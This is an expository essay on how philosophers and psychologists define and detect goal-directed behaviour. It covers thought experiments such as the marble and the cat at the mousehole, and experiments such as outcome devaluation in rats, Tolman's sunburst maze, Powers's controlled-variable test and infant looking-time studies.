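Bedau thinks that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and a steam engine's users benefit from its steady speed. To support this, he imagines a creature whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The object moves exactly as the marble did, but now it contributes to the creature's goal of keeping its balance. Bedau denies that the difference is merely that the marble has become part of a more complicated system, since a marble in a bowl could also be part of a complicated solar system without acquiring a goal.

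The benefit need not go to the system itself, as the steam engine shows. Bedau treats benefit as only a necessary condition, and in a note he weakens even this: an appropriate person may merely have believed or intended that the outcome would be good. He has to allow something like this, because people often pursue things that harm them. This brings his view close to the guise of the good, and makes the case of the man who smashes his own crockery because doing so is wasteful relevant to it.

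Simple creatures are a problem for Bedau too. *E. coli* cannot use the chemical in Lee and McShea's channel as food, so the bacteria gained nothing by swimming towards it, and they presumably had no beliefs about it. Bedau could say that following such gradients usually leads bacteria to food. But then his account depends on this kind of behaviour usually being beneficial, and we need to know which past or possible occasions count.

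We also cannot tell from benefit alone which outcome is the goal. When a woodpecker finds a grub, it gets food and exercise, and it may clear its tree of a pest. If the food and the exercise are both good for it, we need some other reason to say that it was looking for food.

### The cat at the mousehole

Israel Scheffler raised two problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) that are harder to avoid than the marble example. One, the *missing goal-object*, is a problem for feedback accounts. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. If these things do not exist, they cannot send signals that correct anybody's course. If no conditions would lead to the stone, Braithwaite's variancy is also empty. Similarly, a cat may crouch at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside.

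The other problem is that of *multiple goals*. If the cat waits all afternoon and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but it also fits other hypotheses. On the theories we are considering, having a goal just is behaving in a certain way. So if the cat's behaviour fits several goals equally well, nothing seems to make one of them the cat's goal, and the problem is not only a lack of evidence.

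The natural reply is to consider what the cat would have done. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, formulates it roughly as follows:

The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have caught it, adjusting its movements as necessary.

This deals with the empty hole, but there are counterexamples in both directions. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would at that moment have put down some salmon, which the cat prefers. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Douglas Ehring imagines a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but regularly only wounds them. What the bird would do suggests that its goal is to wound.

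Scheffler had anticipated a further difficulty. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for that too, but we would not say that it was crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

We could add that the cat would have caught the mouse *provided that its goal did not change*. This deals with the salmon counterexample, but it uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Adding that nothing would have got in the cat's way doesn't help either, if that just means nothing would have prevented it from catching the mouse. Smith's definition of desire has the same problem, since it needs either an endless list of conditions or a single condition that is empty. Tugby points out that philosophers met the same kinds of counterexample when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility in terms of what would happen.

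An observer may not need a definition, because he can put out a mouse and some cream on different days and see what the cat does. But he has to interpret the result, and what the cat would do if it saw cream is not always a good guide to what it is doing now.

### A picture, a past or a scent

There are three main proposals about what makes it true that the cat is after a mouse.

According to the first proposal, the goal is something the cat represents. Andrew Woodfield defended such a view in *Teleology* (1976). As Okasha reports it in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), our core concept of having a goal involves wanting to achieve it, and we extend the concept to processes that come from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. A cat can want a mouse that isn't there, and it can want a mouse without wanting cream, so the proposal solves both of Scheffler's problems.

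Woodfield's account has more trouble with simpler systems. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is directed at an end, but nothing in its genetic material resembles a desire. Frederick Adams holds that even a thermostat represents its goal by the position of its dial. Tugby doubts that this is more than a metaphor. The dial sets the temperature, but people read it as standing for 20 degrees, and it is hard to say what would make it stand for 20 degrees *to the thermostat*. Woodfield himself regarded such talk as an analogy with minds.

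The second proposal appeals to the past. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Larry Wright says that a creature does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring about the goal, and the creature does it *because* it tends to bring about the goal. Either natural selection or learning can make the second condition true. If cats wait at mouseholes because waiting there has often led to mice, this cat is after a mouse even if the hole is empty. It is not after cream, because waiting at mouseholes has never led to cream. The marble has no goal, because it would roll to the bottom whatever happened when it got there.

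But a behaviour's history may not identify the end we would infer from watching it. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which rise and sink over the course of a day. Experiments with lamps show that they are following the light, so Wright says their goal is to keep the light around them constant. Wright thinks the *function* of this behaviour is to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Either way, natural selection favoured the behaviour because of something correlated with the light. In a safe tank with a lamp, the plankton would still follow the lamp.

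Selection also seems unnecessary for having a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener point out that a weapon could pursue victims whom its designer never meant it to hit. Such a weapon would be pursuing them without having been designed or selected to do so.

The biologist Ernst Mayr combined elements of both proposals. He held that a process is goal-directed if it is guided by an evolved program, mainly in the creature's DNA, that encodes its end point. Nagel objected that we judge a salmon to be heading for its native stream by watching it, not by inspecting its program. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Okasha is right, but Nagel's objection still matters to an observer, who needs to be able to tell whether a process is goal-directed.

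The third proposal comes from Daniel McShea, who argues that goal-directed things move within a larger external *field*, which guides them back when they stray. For a bacterium the field is the chemical gradient, and for someone groping for a light switch in the dark it is the surface of the wall. McShea is describing a structure that he thinks nearly all goal-directed systems share, rather than offering a definition.

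A field can exist without the thing it normally leads to. The smell of mice may keep a cat at a hole that the mice have left, just as the chemical in the channel guided bacteria that could not feed on it. An observer can also manipulate a field, for instance by moving the smell. But no gradient leads to the philosopher's stone, so McShea would have to find some other field that guides the alchemist. The same field can also guide different creatures to different places. The smell of a cat might attract a dog and repel a mouse. To know where a field will lead a creature, we also have to know how the creature responds to it, which again depends on something inside the creature.

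Representation seems to best explain the alchemist's behaviour, and the cat's if cats can think of mice. It is much less convincing for plankton, since McShea's field better predicts what they will do next and Wright's history better explains why they do it. There may be no single answer for all three cases.

### Is there always a fact about the goal?

Okasha questions Mayr and Nagel's assumption that, apart from a few difficult cases, they knew which processes were goal-directed. Both tested their definitions against these judgments. But biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed", and it is not a technical term in biology as "function" is. People might be projecting goals onto nature. For example, evolutionary biologists say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. This can be a useful way of working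 out why the behaviour evolved, even if the rat has no such thoughts.

If Okasha's suspicion is right, it would explain why philosophers have had so much trouble with the marble. They kept adjusting their definitions to exclude it because it did not *seem* to have a goal, and this impression may depend more on how people think than on what marbles do. But it does not follow that every goal is a projection, since a house with a thermostat really does differ from one with a steady stove, whatever we call the difference.

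Tugby takes the opposite view, that being directed at a goal may be a real property that cannot be reduced to anything simpler. He suggests that it is a *power*, a disposition that points towards a particular outcome whether or not it ever occurs. On this view, the cat's goal of catching a mouse explains why it would chase one, but having that goal does not consist in facts about what the cat would do. This avoids the circular definitions and allows for failure. Tugby admits that it is unclear whether a power can be directed at something impossible, so the alchemist may still be a problem. The view also gives an observer no new way to find out which power the cat has.

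Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goal-directedness by how a creature's present activities depend on one another. A heart is supposed to pump blood because its pumping sustains the other organs, which in turn sustain the heart. They think that habits can form a similar network, each helping to sustain the others, and that a goal is a temporary constraint that organises some of them. A creature makes a mistake when its habits and goals fail to fit together. This gives them a standard of success and failure that does not depend on how the creature's ancestors evolved.

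They propose three minimal requirements for behaviour of this kind. First, the creature has to begin an action that is distinguishable by its relation to a goal. Second, it has to adjust the action or switch strategies when something disturbs it. Third, it has to finish appropriately, by registering success and moving on, by persisting if it has not succeeded, or by giving up in a way that makes sense given its other goals. A thermostat meets the second requirement, but it is doubtful whether it meets the third, since it never stops maintaining 20 degrees and turns to something else.

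Older definitions focused more on how a creature reaches its goal than on what it does afterwards. But what it does afterwards can help with the problem of multiple goals. Suppose we give the cat its bowl of cream. If it drinks the cream and goes to sleep, it may only have wanted something to eat. If it goes back to the mousehole instead, it was probably after the mouse, unless it is still hungry.

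## How do experiments find out which end a creature pursues?

Putting down a bowl of cream for the cat is a simple experiment, and psychologists have run better-controlled ones for about a century. Most of these change the route to the supposed end, make the end worthless, disturb it, or supply it by some other means. Each method rules out a different rival explanation of the creature's behaviour. However, other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the most famous results.

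### Swimming to the food

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a rat learned a maze as a chain of movements, with the feel of each movement triggering the next. Harvey Carr and John B. Watson found some evidence for this in 1908. When they shortened the alleys of a maze their rats knew well, the rats often ran headlong into the end walls.

D. A. Macfarlane tested the idea in *The Role of Kinesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930) by making rats swim through a flooded maze to reach food. Once they knew the way, he put a floor under the water so that they had to use their legs quite differently. The change disturbed them only briefly, and they went on to the food with few errors. If they had learned a sequence of strokes, they should have had to relearn the maze.

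This rules out a fixed chain of movements, but it does not show that the rats were after the food. A rat might have learned to go left at one corner and right at the next, moving however the floor allowed, without expecting anything at the end. To rule that out, an experimenter has to make the learned turns useless.

### The sunburst maze

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, run through a walled alley and follow a path with several turns to a food box. After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and surrounded the table with 18 new paths radiating outward. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

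Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6. Tolman and his co-authors counted choices among only twelve of the paths, so we would expect four or five rats on each by chance. Nine per cent took the two paths nearest the old route, which a rat should have chosen if it had only learned to set off in that direction.

The rats may have just run towards the light. A lamp just behind the food box was the only light in the room, and it stayed there during the test. Tolman and colleagues replied that the rats used it as a landmark. During training the rats had run at it head-on, but on path 6 they met it at an angle of 50 degrees. If they had chosen path 6 because the light there looked enough like the old light, they should have been nearly as willing to take paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees. Only five rats took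 either. But the rats could still have simply headed for the lamp, since path 6 led almost straight to it.

The result has been very hard to repeat. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, including the original, which together reported 47 experiments. The animals or people preferred the shortcut more than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. None of the six studies published in the twenty years after the original found the shortcut effect.

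Duvelle and Grieves consider several peculiarities of the first experiment. The rats came from strains selected for their performance in another maze, where they had just spent 18 days. Eight first ran down one of the six short paths that Tolman left out of his count, so he recorded their second choice instead. None of this satisfactorily explains the difference, partly because two later teams closely copied the apparatus and training schedule and still found no shortcutting.

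Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had people learn a virtual maze of the same shape, with no lamp or other distinctive object near the goal. The participants did not choose the corridor that led most directly to the goal either.

These people may have wanted to reach the goal but not known where it was. Tolman and his co-authors said the same of the 34 rats that missed the shortcut, and thought a few more days of training would have helped. A rat can also want the food, know where it is, and think it safer to rejoin the old path beyond the block, which David Olton suggested would be a sensible response. Duvelle and Grieves found that animals did not favour the neighbouring path that was more likely to meet the old route. They think many of the animals were repeating a response that the place itself had come to trigger.

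Tolman and colleagues also meant the experiment to settle what an expectation is. They first considered defining "this rat expects food at L" as a tendency to run down the path it was trained on. They rejected this because it made their theory no different from the theory that rats learn only responses to stimuli. They proposed instead that a hungry rat expects food at L if and only if it would take the path pointing directly to L when its usual path was blocked. This definition has the same problem as the simple definitions of desire, because a rat that knew where the food was but preferred the old route would not count as expecting food there.

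### Spoiling the pellets

Another method keeps the route the same and changes what the creature thinks of the outcome. Suppose Ana walks to the bakery every morning and buys bread. One evening, at a friend's house, bread makes her violently ill. If she stays at home the next morning, it seems she had been going to the bakery for the bread.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first experiment of this kind in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate the pellets away from the lever and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A control group had the same pellets and the same illness, but the two were separated in time. Both groups could then press the lever again,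 but no pellets came.

| Group | Training | Treatment without the lever | Test without pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Pressing earns pellets | Illness follows the pellets | Rats press less if they press for the pellets, but as much as the others if they press from habit |
| Unpaired | Pressing earns pellets | Pellets and illness come at separate times | Rats provide the rate for comparison |

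The rats in the paired group pressed less. This rules out *habit*, which psychologists define as a response that a situation triggers whatever the creature now thinks of the outcome. If rewards had simply trained the rats to press when they saw the lever, the illness should have made no difference, since they had never been ill while pressing. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought pellets and that the pellets were now nasty.

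This is why the test must be unrewarded. If pellets had arrived, each press would have produced something disgusting, and even a habit would have weakened. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as the others as long as no pellets came, but pressed less when pressing earned pellets again. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have wrongly concluded that the rats had been pressing for the sucrose all along.

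The rats in the unpaired group were ill too, so a general drop in activity after illness can't explain the difference between the groups. Robert Rescorla ruled out a general loss of appetite by training rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After he paired one of the foods with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned that food. We can conclude that they had been doing it to get that particular food, rather than food in general.

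### Rats that have to taste it again

The method works only if the experimenter has changed what the rat wants. Balleine and colleagues report that this is harder than it looks. In several earlier experiments, rats that had been ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing for it in an unrewarded test unless they had tasted it again before the test. The illness had made the sucrose disgusting, but the rats apparently had to drink it again to find that out.

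Rescorla's rats, however, did not need a second taste. To explain the disagreement, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Eight had the injection immediately afterwards and eight had it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. In the unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and those that then tasted the sugar again also performed the first action less often.

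So the same rat can seem to act for the sugar when we measure one response and from habit when we measure another. A researcher who measured only the first response, and did not let the rats taste the sugar again, might have called it a habit. It is more accurate to say that the rats were still after something they did not yet know they disliked. The woman who reached for the petrol was in a similar position.

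### Training and habit

Many experiments have found that rats stop being sensitive to the value of a reward after long training. The usual account is that repetition turns an action performed for an end into a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) argues that repetition is not enough. In some procedures, lever-pressing becomes a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But when Bouton's laboratory rewarded rats only during a 30-second tone, their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and more than a thousand rewards.

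With that schedule, a rat earned a pellet in only half the tones. When the experimenters arranged for it to earn at least one in every tone, habit did develop, although the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also reports that a habit can turn back into an action for an end, for example when the rat moves to a different box or gets an unexpected reward. We therefore cannot tell from a creature's past training whether it is acting for an end now.

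Human habits have been much harder to produce in the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys to earn two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies could not reproduce the difference. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), reported five failed attempts to induce habits by overtraining people.

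Two of the three teams noticed that most people in *both* groups kept pressing, and suggested that one day had been enough to create a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the food, which they didn't have to eat on the spot. They might have been saving it for later, trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing because they were bored.

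To test this, they used money instead of food. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. One of the two rewards then became a loss, so pressing for it cost money. The length of training again made no difference, but now most people in both groups stopped pressing for that reward. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instruction about the loss. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams, they found that people whose liking for the food had fallen least were the most likely to appear to act out of habit.

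The other standard test changes what the action does. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review from 2019, calls an action goal-directed only if it responds both to the value of its consequences and to whether it still causes them. An experimenter can therefore make pressing *prevent* the reward and see whether people stop. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test does not reveal the expected habits either. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition did not increase habitual responding, although people said their responses felt more automatic. However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a procedure that does produce habits in people.

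We learn more from a devaluation test when the creature stops than when it carries on. If it stops after we spoil the outcome, it was probably acting for that outcome. If it carries on, it may be acting from habit or pursuing something else, or we may have failed to spoil the outcome. Ana might walk to the bakery the morning after her illness out of habit, or because she only ever wanted to see the baker.

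### The test for the controlled variable

William T. Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, thought that experimenters had been watching the wrong thing. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that people act to keep what they perceive close to some preferred value. Their actions have to vary because the world keeps pushing the value away. To find out what someone is doing, we should therefore look for what stays the same while her movements change. His *test for the controlled variable* goes roughly like this:

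1. Guess a variable that the agent may be keeping at a preferred value.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do to the variable if the agent did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough that the agent could cancel it, and measure what the variable does.
4. If the variable changes as much as predicted, drop the guess and try another.
5. If it changes much less, look for what cancelled the disturbance, and make sure that this was the agent's doing.
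6. Check that the agent can sense the variable. If we block the sense, the variable should start to drift.
7. Try other disturbances, and refine the guess until no similar variable fits the results better.

We can try this on the house with the thermostat, again on a day when it is 10 degrees outside. Opening the window does not cool the house, because the boiler makes up for the lost heat. So the system is controlling a temperature, but we don't yet know which one. If we shut the window and press ice against the thermostat's metal strip, the boiler runs without stopping and the house heats up towards 40 degrees. The system is therefore controlling the temperature of the strip. The house usually stays at 20 degrees because the strip is usually as warm as the room.

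The marble in the bowl would pass the first few steps if we predicted that a push would make it roll as far as it would on a table. It fails the sixth step because it has no sense to block. The sixth step works better than Nagel's requirement of independent parts, but it requires Powers to say what counts as sensing.

Powers liked to demonstrate the test with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds the end of one band and tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table, while the experimenter moves the end of the other. Whenever he pulls his end back, she pulls hers back too. She can carry on if we hide his hand and leave the knot in view, but not if we hide the knot. So she isn't simply responding to his hand, or mirroring it as a game, with the knot's position as a by-product, as an onlooker who didn't know her aim might think.

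Richard Marken, who developed Powers's ideas, used the same principle in a computer demonstration that picks out what a person intends. One handle moves several shapes on a screen, and the computer also pushes each shape about in its own random way. The person silently chooses one shape to control. For each shape, position is the sum of the handle's movement *h* and the disturbance *d*. If *h* and *d* are unrelated, their variances add up:

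Var(h + d) = Var(h) + Var(d)

Suppose a person's movements affect every shape on a screen, but she is trying to hold only one still. If her movements and the disturbance to each shape both have a variance of 100, the shapes she is ignoring should have a variance of about 200. The shape she is holding still might have a variance of 10, because her movements nearly cancel the disturbance to it.

Researchers have also applied the idea to animals. Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis (2011) studied rats that were eating while another rat tried to steal their food. The thief's movements served as the disturbances. The eater's dodges varied a good deal in size and direction, but keeping a certain distance from the thief would explain much of this variation.

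Tracking results like the one with the knot are easy to reproduce, but they do little to support Powers's larger claim that all behaviour works this way. Anyone who keeps the knot over the dot has to move against the disturbance, so the high correlation confirms that she is controlling the knot and shows little else. The test also suits ends that a creature maintains better than ends it achieves once. We can nudge a driver's car every few seconds to see whether she is keeping to her lane, but it is harder to repeatedly disturb someone's efforts to get married. Even if we establish that the driver is keeping to her lane, we still don't know what further end this serves, such as reaching a particular destination.

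### Supplying the end by other means

If two activities serve one end, success in one should reduce the need for the other. Students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin began testing this in Berlin in the 1920s. Maria Ovsiankina interrupted people in the middle of small tasks and left them alone, and most went back to finish although nobody had asked them to. Another student, Lissner, gave children a second task after interrupting the first. If finishing the second made them less likely to return to the first, she concluded that it had served as a substitute. Similar tasks made better substitutes. Ghibellini and Meier (2025) pooled the later experiments and found that people do tend to resume interrupted tasks, but found no support for Bluma Zeigarnik's better-known claim that people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones.

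Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer extended the idea to larger ends in *Symbolic Self-Completion* (1982). Someone who wants to be a musician or a lawyer can pursue that end through training, work, possessions, or getting others to see her as one. If these all serve the same end, a person who falls short in one should rely more on another. Wicklund and Gollwitzer found, for example, that business students with weaker grades and fewer job offers were more likely to have the expensive watches and briefcases of successful businessmen.

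The watches alone are weak evidence, because students who care about watches may study less. In an experiment published in 2009, Gollwitzer and colleagues controlled which students got a substitute for studying. Law students wrote down how they meant to make the most of their legal training. The experimenter read and acknowledged some students' answers but ignored the others'. When the students were then given time to work on legal cases, those whose intentions had been acknowledged stopped sooner. If they had been studying only to learn the law, the acknowledgement should not have mattered, since it taught them nothing. It would matter if they were studying partly to *be* lawyers in their own eyes and other people's. On that explanation, recognition and study were both constitutive means to one end, so a little recognition could replace some study.

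The acknowledged students may instead have relaxed, or felt that they had already pleased the experimenter. A substitution experiment therefore needs a comparison with something equally pleasant that does not serve the supposed end, such as praise for the students' tennis. Also, most of the later evidence for self-completion comes from studies that test the theory in new ways instead of repeating old experiments. For example, Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2009) found that professors with fewer publications and citations listed more titles in their email signatures. Such results make the theory more plausible, but they do not show how reliable the original findings were.

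### How many roads there are

Arie Kruglanski and colleagues turned these ideas into a general account in *A Theory of Goal Systems* (2002). They picture a person's ends and means as a network, and call it *equifinality* when several means serve one end. In *How Many Roads Lead to Rome?*, Kruglanski, Pierro and Sheveland (2011) found that people with more means available for an end were less committed to each of the means but more committed to the end.

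Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each means has a 50 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent. With one means, a person has a 50 per cent chance of achieving her end, and no chance if she gives up that means. With three, her chance is 87.5 per cent, and giving one up lowers it only to 75 per cent. Having more means makes the end more attainable, and so more sensible to pursue, but it also makes each means easier to do without.

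Part of the relation may arise because someone who badly wants an end looks for more ways to achieve it. Experiments that vary the number of means avoid this problem, but they have also qualified the result. Szu-chi Huang and Ying Zhang (2013) found that several means motivate people more than a single one when they are just starting out, but less when they are close to finishing. Jordan Etkin and Rebecca Ratner (2012) similarly found that variety among means helps people who have made little progress towards an end and discourages people who have made a lot. Perhaps people who are starting out want to know whether they can achieve the end at all, while those who have nearly finished want to know what to do next.

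If Kruglanski is right, an observer can easily misread a person who gives up an activity without regret. When the bakery shuts for good, Ana may shrug because she hardly cares about bread, or because she can buy it at four other shops. To find out which, the observer would have to close those shops too and see how she reacts.

### What infants expect

People attribute ends to others all the time without running these experiments, and they begin very young. Infants can't tell us what they think, so researchers measure how long they look. An infant who has seen the same event many times gets bored, and looks longer again when something strikes her as new.

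Amanda Woodward, in *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998), showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand either made the same movement and grasped the other toy, or moved to the other side and grasped the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, so they seem to have noticed which toy the hand reached for more than how it moved. Six-month-olds did the same, and the effect was weaker at five months. Infants showed no such effect when a rod touched the toy, which suggests that the hand had not merely drawn their attention to the toy.

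Swapping the toys, like closing the bakery, separates two things that had always gone together. The design also requires a second toy. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) found that five-month-olds would attribute a goal even to a box that moved by itself, provided it had approached one object when another was available. If only one object had been present at first, the infants did not seem surprised when the box later went to a different one. Their response was reasonable, because approaching the only object in sight is no evidence of a preference for it.

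György Gergely and colleagues tested whether infants expect an agent to choose sensible means. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), infants watched a film in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although it was the familiar movement, as though they wondered why the circle was still jumping. Other infants, who had first seen the same jump when the barrier was not in the way, did not look longer at either movement. The first group was therefore not simply responding to an unfamiliar path or to the excitement of a jump. The circles had no ends, so the experiment shows what leads infants to attribute an end to something, which may differ from what it takes for a creature to have one.

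Some evidence for early goal attribution has not held up. In an eye-tracking study by Erin Cannon and Amanda Woodward (2012), 11-month-olds saw a hand start to move after two objects had swapped places, and they looked ahead to the object it had reached for before. When Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in several laboratories, the infants looked ahead along the hand's old *path*. A large project led by Kelsey Lucca (2025) also failed to confirm that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes him down; about half chose the helper. Infants could recognise that the climber was trying to get up the hill and still not care who helped him, so the second failure bears less directly on goal attribution. The first is more serious, at least for the claim that infants use goals to predict what will happen next. It leaves open whether they use goals to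 make sense of what they have just seen.

Shari Liu and colleagues asked whether infants can also tell how *much* an agent wants something. In *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals from the Costs of Actions* (2017), they showed 80 infants, over three experiments, an animated character that reached two targets equally often but would go to more trouble for one of them. It might jump a low wall for the first target and refuse a medium one, but jump a medium wall for the second and refuse only a high one. If the character acts only when the value of a target exceeds the cost of reaching it, we can write

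cost(low) < value(first) < cost(medium) < value(second) < cost(high)

and so the second target must be worth more to it. When both targets were then within easy reach, the infants looked longer if the character chose the first. The result was the same whether the cost was the height of a wall, the width of a gap or the steepness of a slope, so the infants were probably not relying on one visual feature. They could not have relied on how often the character reached each target either, because the numbers were equal.

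The inference works only if the observer correctly judges how difficult or unpleasant each action is for the creature. A character that refuses the medium wall may place little value on the first target, or it may have hurt its leg since it last jumped. The films kept the character's abilities constant, but nobody can do that for Ana. If she will walk two miles for the baker's company but only one for bread, she may value the company more, or she may have found that the two-mile walk is prettier.

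## Can different ends explain the same behaviour?

The pretty walk is one example of a general problem. An observer who uses Ana's behaviour to work out what she wants has to assume something about what she believes and what else she cares about. If he changes that assumption, he may infer a different end from the same behaviour.

### Adjusting the belief to fit the desire

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both argued in 1957 that behaviour expresses a desire only in combination with beliefs and other desires. They were criticising behaviourism, the view that states of mind are only dispositions to behave in certain ways. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gives the usual illustration. Suppose wanting an ice cream is a disposition to grasp one when somebody offers it. A person who wants an ice cream will not grasp it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke,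 or if she would rather not owe the other person a favour.

Geach's own example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market place. If Johnson got there before the rain started, onlookers could not have guessed that he believed it would rain unless they knew that he wanted to get wet.

Chisholm, in *Intentional Inexistence*, shows that each repair to a behaviourist definition of expectation brings in another belief or desire, which the definition was supposed to do without. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. We might define this as a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil and missing her would disrupt. But he could meet her and take her for somebody else, so we have to add that he recognises her. He could also meet her there while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised, so we have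 to add that he believes he is at the railway station.

Smith's definition of desire, as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about, already mentions beliefs, so it escapes this criticism. But it leaves an observer with two unknowns. Suppose that on the morning when the bakery is closed, Ana walks to the baker's home. We took this as a sign that she wanted the baker's company. She might instead want bread, and believe that the baker has taken yesterday's loaves home and gone out to the supermarket. If we multiply the value of each thing by her estimate of the chance of finding it, and add the results, the two explanations come out exactly equal:

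| | Ana wants company | Ana wants bread |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of company and of bread | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 |
| Chance of finding the baker at home and at the supermarket | 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% |
| Chance of finding bread at the baker's home and at the supermarket | 10% and 90% | 90% and 10% |
| Expected value of going to the baker's home | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Expected value of going to the supermarket | 1.9 | 1.9 |

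Measuring how far she would walk to each place would not help, because the expected values are the same as well as the choice.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, worries that such trade-offs could make any explanation fit. If an animal screams when an eagle appears, we could say that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will kill the bird. Bennett thinks we can rule this out in a principled way. An animal's beliefs should depend on its surroundings and what it can sense of them. Its basic desires should stay fairly constant unless its condition changes in a way we can discover, such as when it has just gorged itself. We can apply both tests to Ana. If nothing she has seen or heard suggests that there are loaves at the baker's home, the bread explanation looks contrived. And if she wants bread, she should be less keen to go there when she already has plenty.

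These tests work less well for ends that usually go together. Suppose an animal calls when a predator is near, and its companions hide. The caller may want them to *believe* that there is a predator, or it may just want them to hide. Bennett suggests looking at cases in which the companions respond differently, some by running and others by freezing or climbing, each in a way that suits the presence of a predator. Supposing that the caller wants to inform them is simpler than supposing that it wants a long list of movements. But he notices that all these responses have the same result, that the companions avoid being eaten, and the caller may want only that. He concludes that to show that an animal wants to produce a belief, we would need a case in which the others could use the information for several purposes.

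### What an interpreter assumes

Interpretationists think that constraints like Bennett's determine what a person believes and wants, rather than just helping an observer guess. But they disagree about what the constraints are.

Donald Davidson began with language. If a friend calls a passing boat a yawl when it looks to you like a ketch, he may have misjudged the boat or he may use the word "yawl" differently. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's meanings or beliefs has to work out both together. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of charity*.

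For desires, Davidson drew on decision theory. Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how to separate what a person wants from what she believes by offering her bets. If Ana does not care which side of a coin wins her the better of two prizes, she must think the two sides equally likely. And if she is then indifferent between a bun and a toss of the coin for a loaf or nothing, we know that

value(bun) = ½ value(loaf) + ½ value(nothing)

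But Ana has to understand the bets, and the experimenter normally explains them in words. Davidson therefore wanted a theory that would work out what a person means, believes and desires all at once.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes indeterminacy as the lack of a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Davidson thought this mostly harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. His view is plausible if the rival interpretations only describe the same pattern differently, but the principle of charity can also leave a choice between different ends. Suppose Ana walks to the bakery on a public holiday and finds it shut. She may have wanted bread and forgotten the holiday, or remembered the holiday and wanted the walk. Either interpretation makes her mostly right and mostly rational,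 so both are charitable.

The principle of charity may also be too strong. McGinn (1986) objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if interpreters had to treat people's beliefs as mostly true, the sceptic's traditional doubts about the world and other minds would never arise, which he thinks is absurd.

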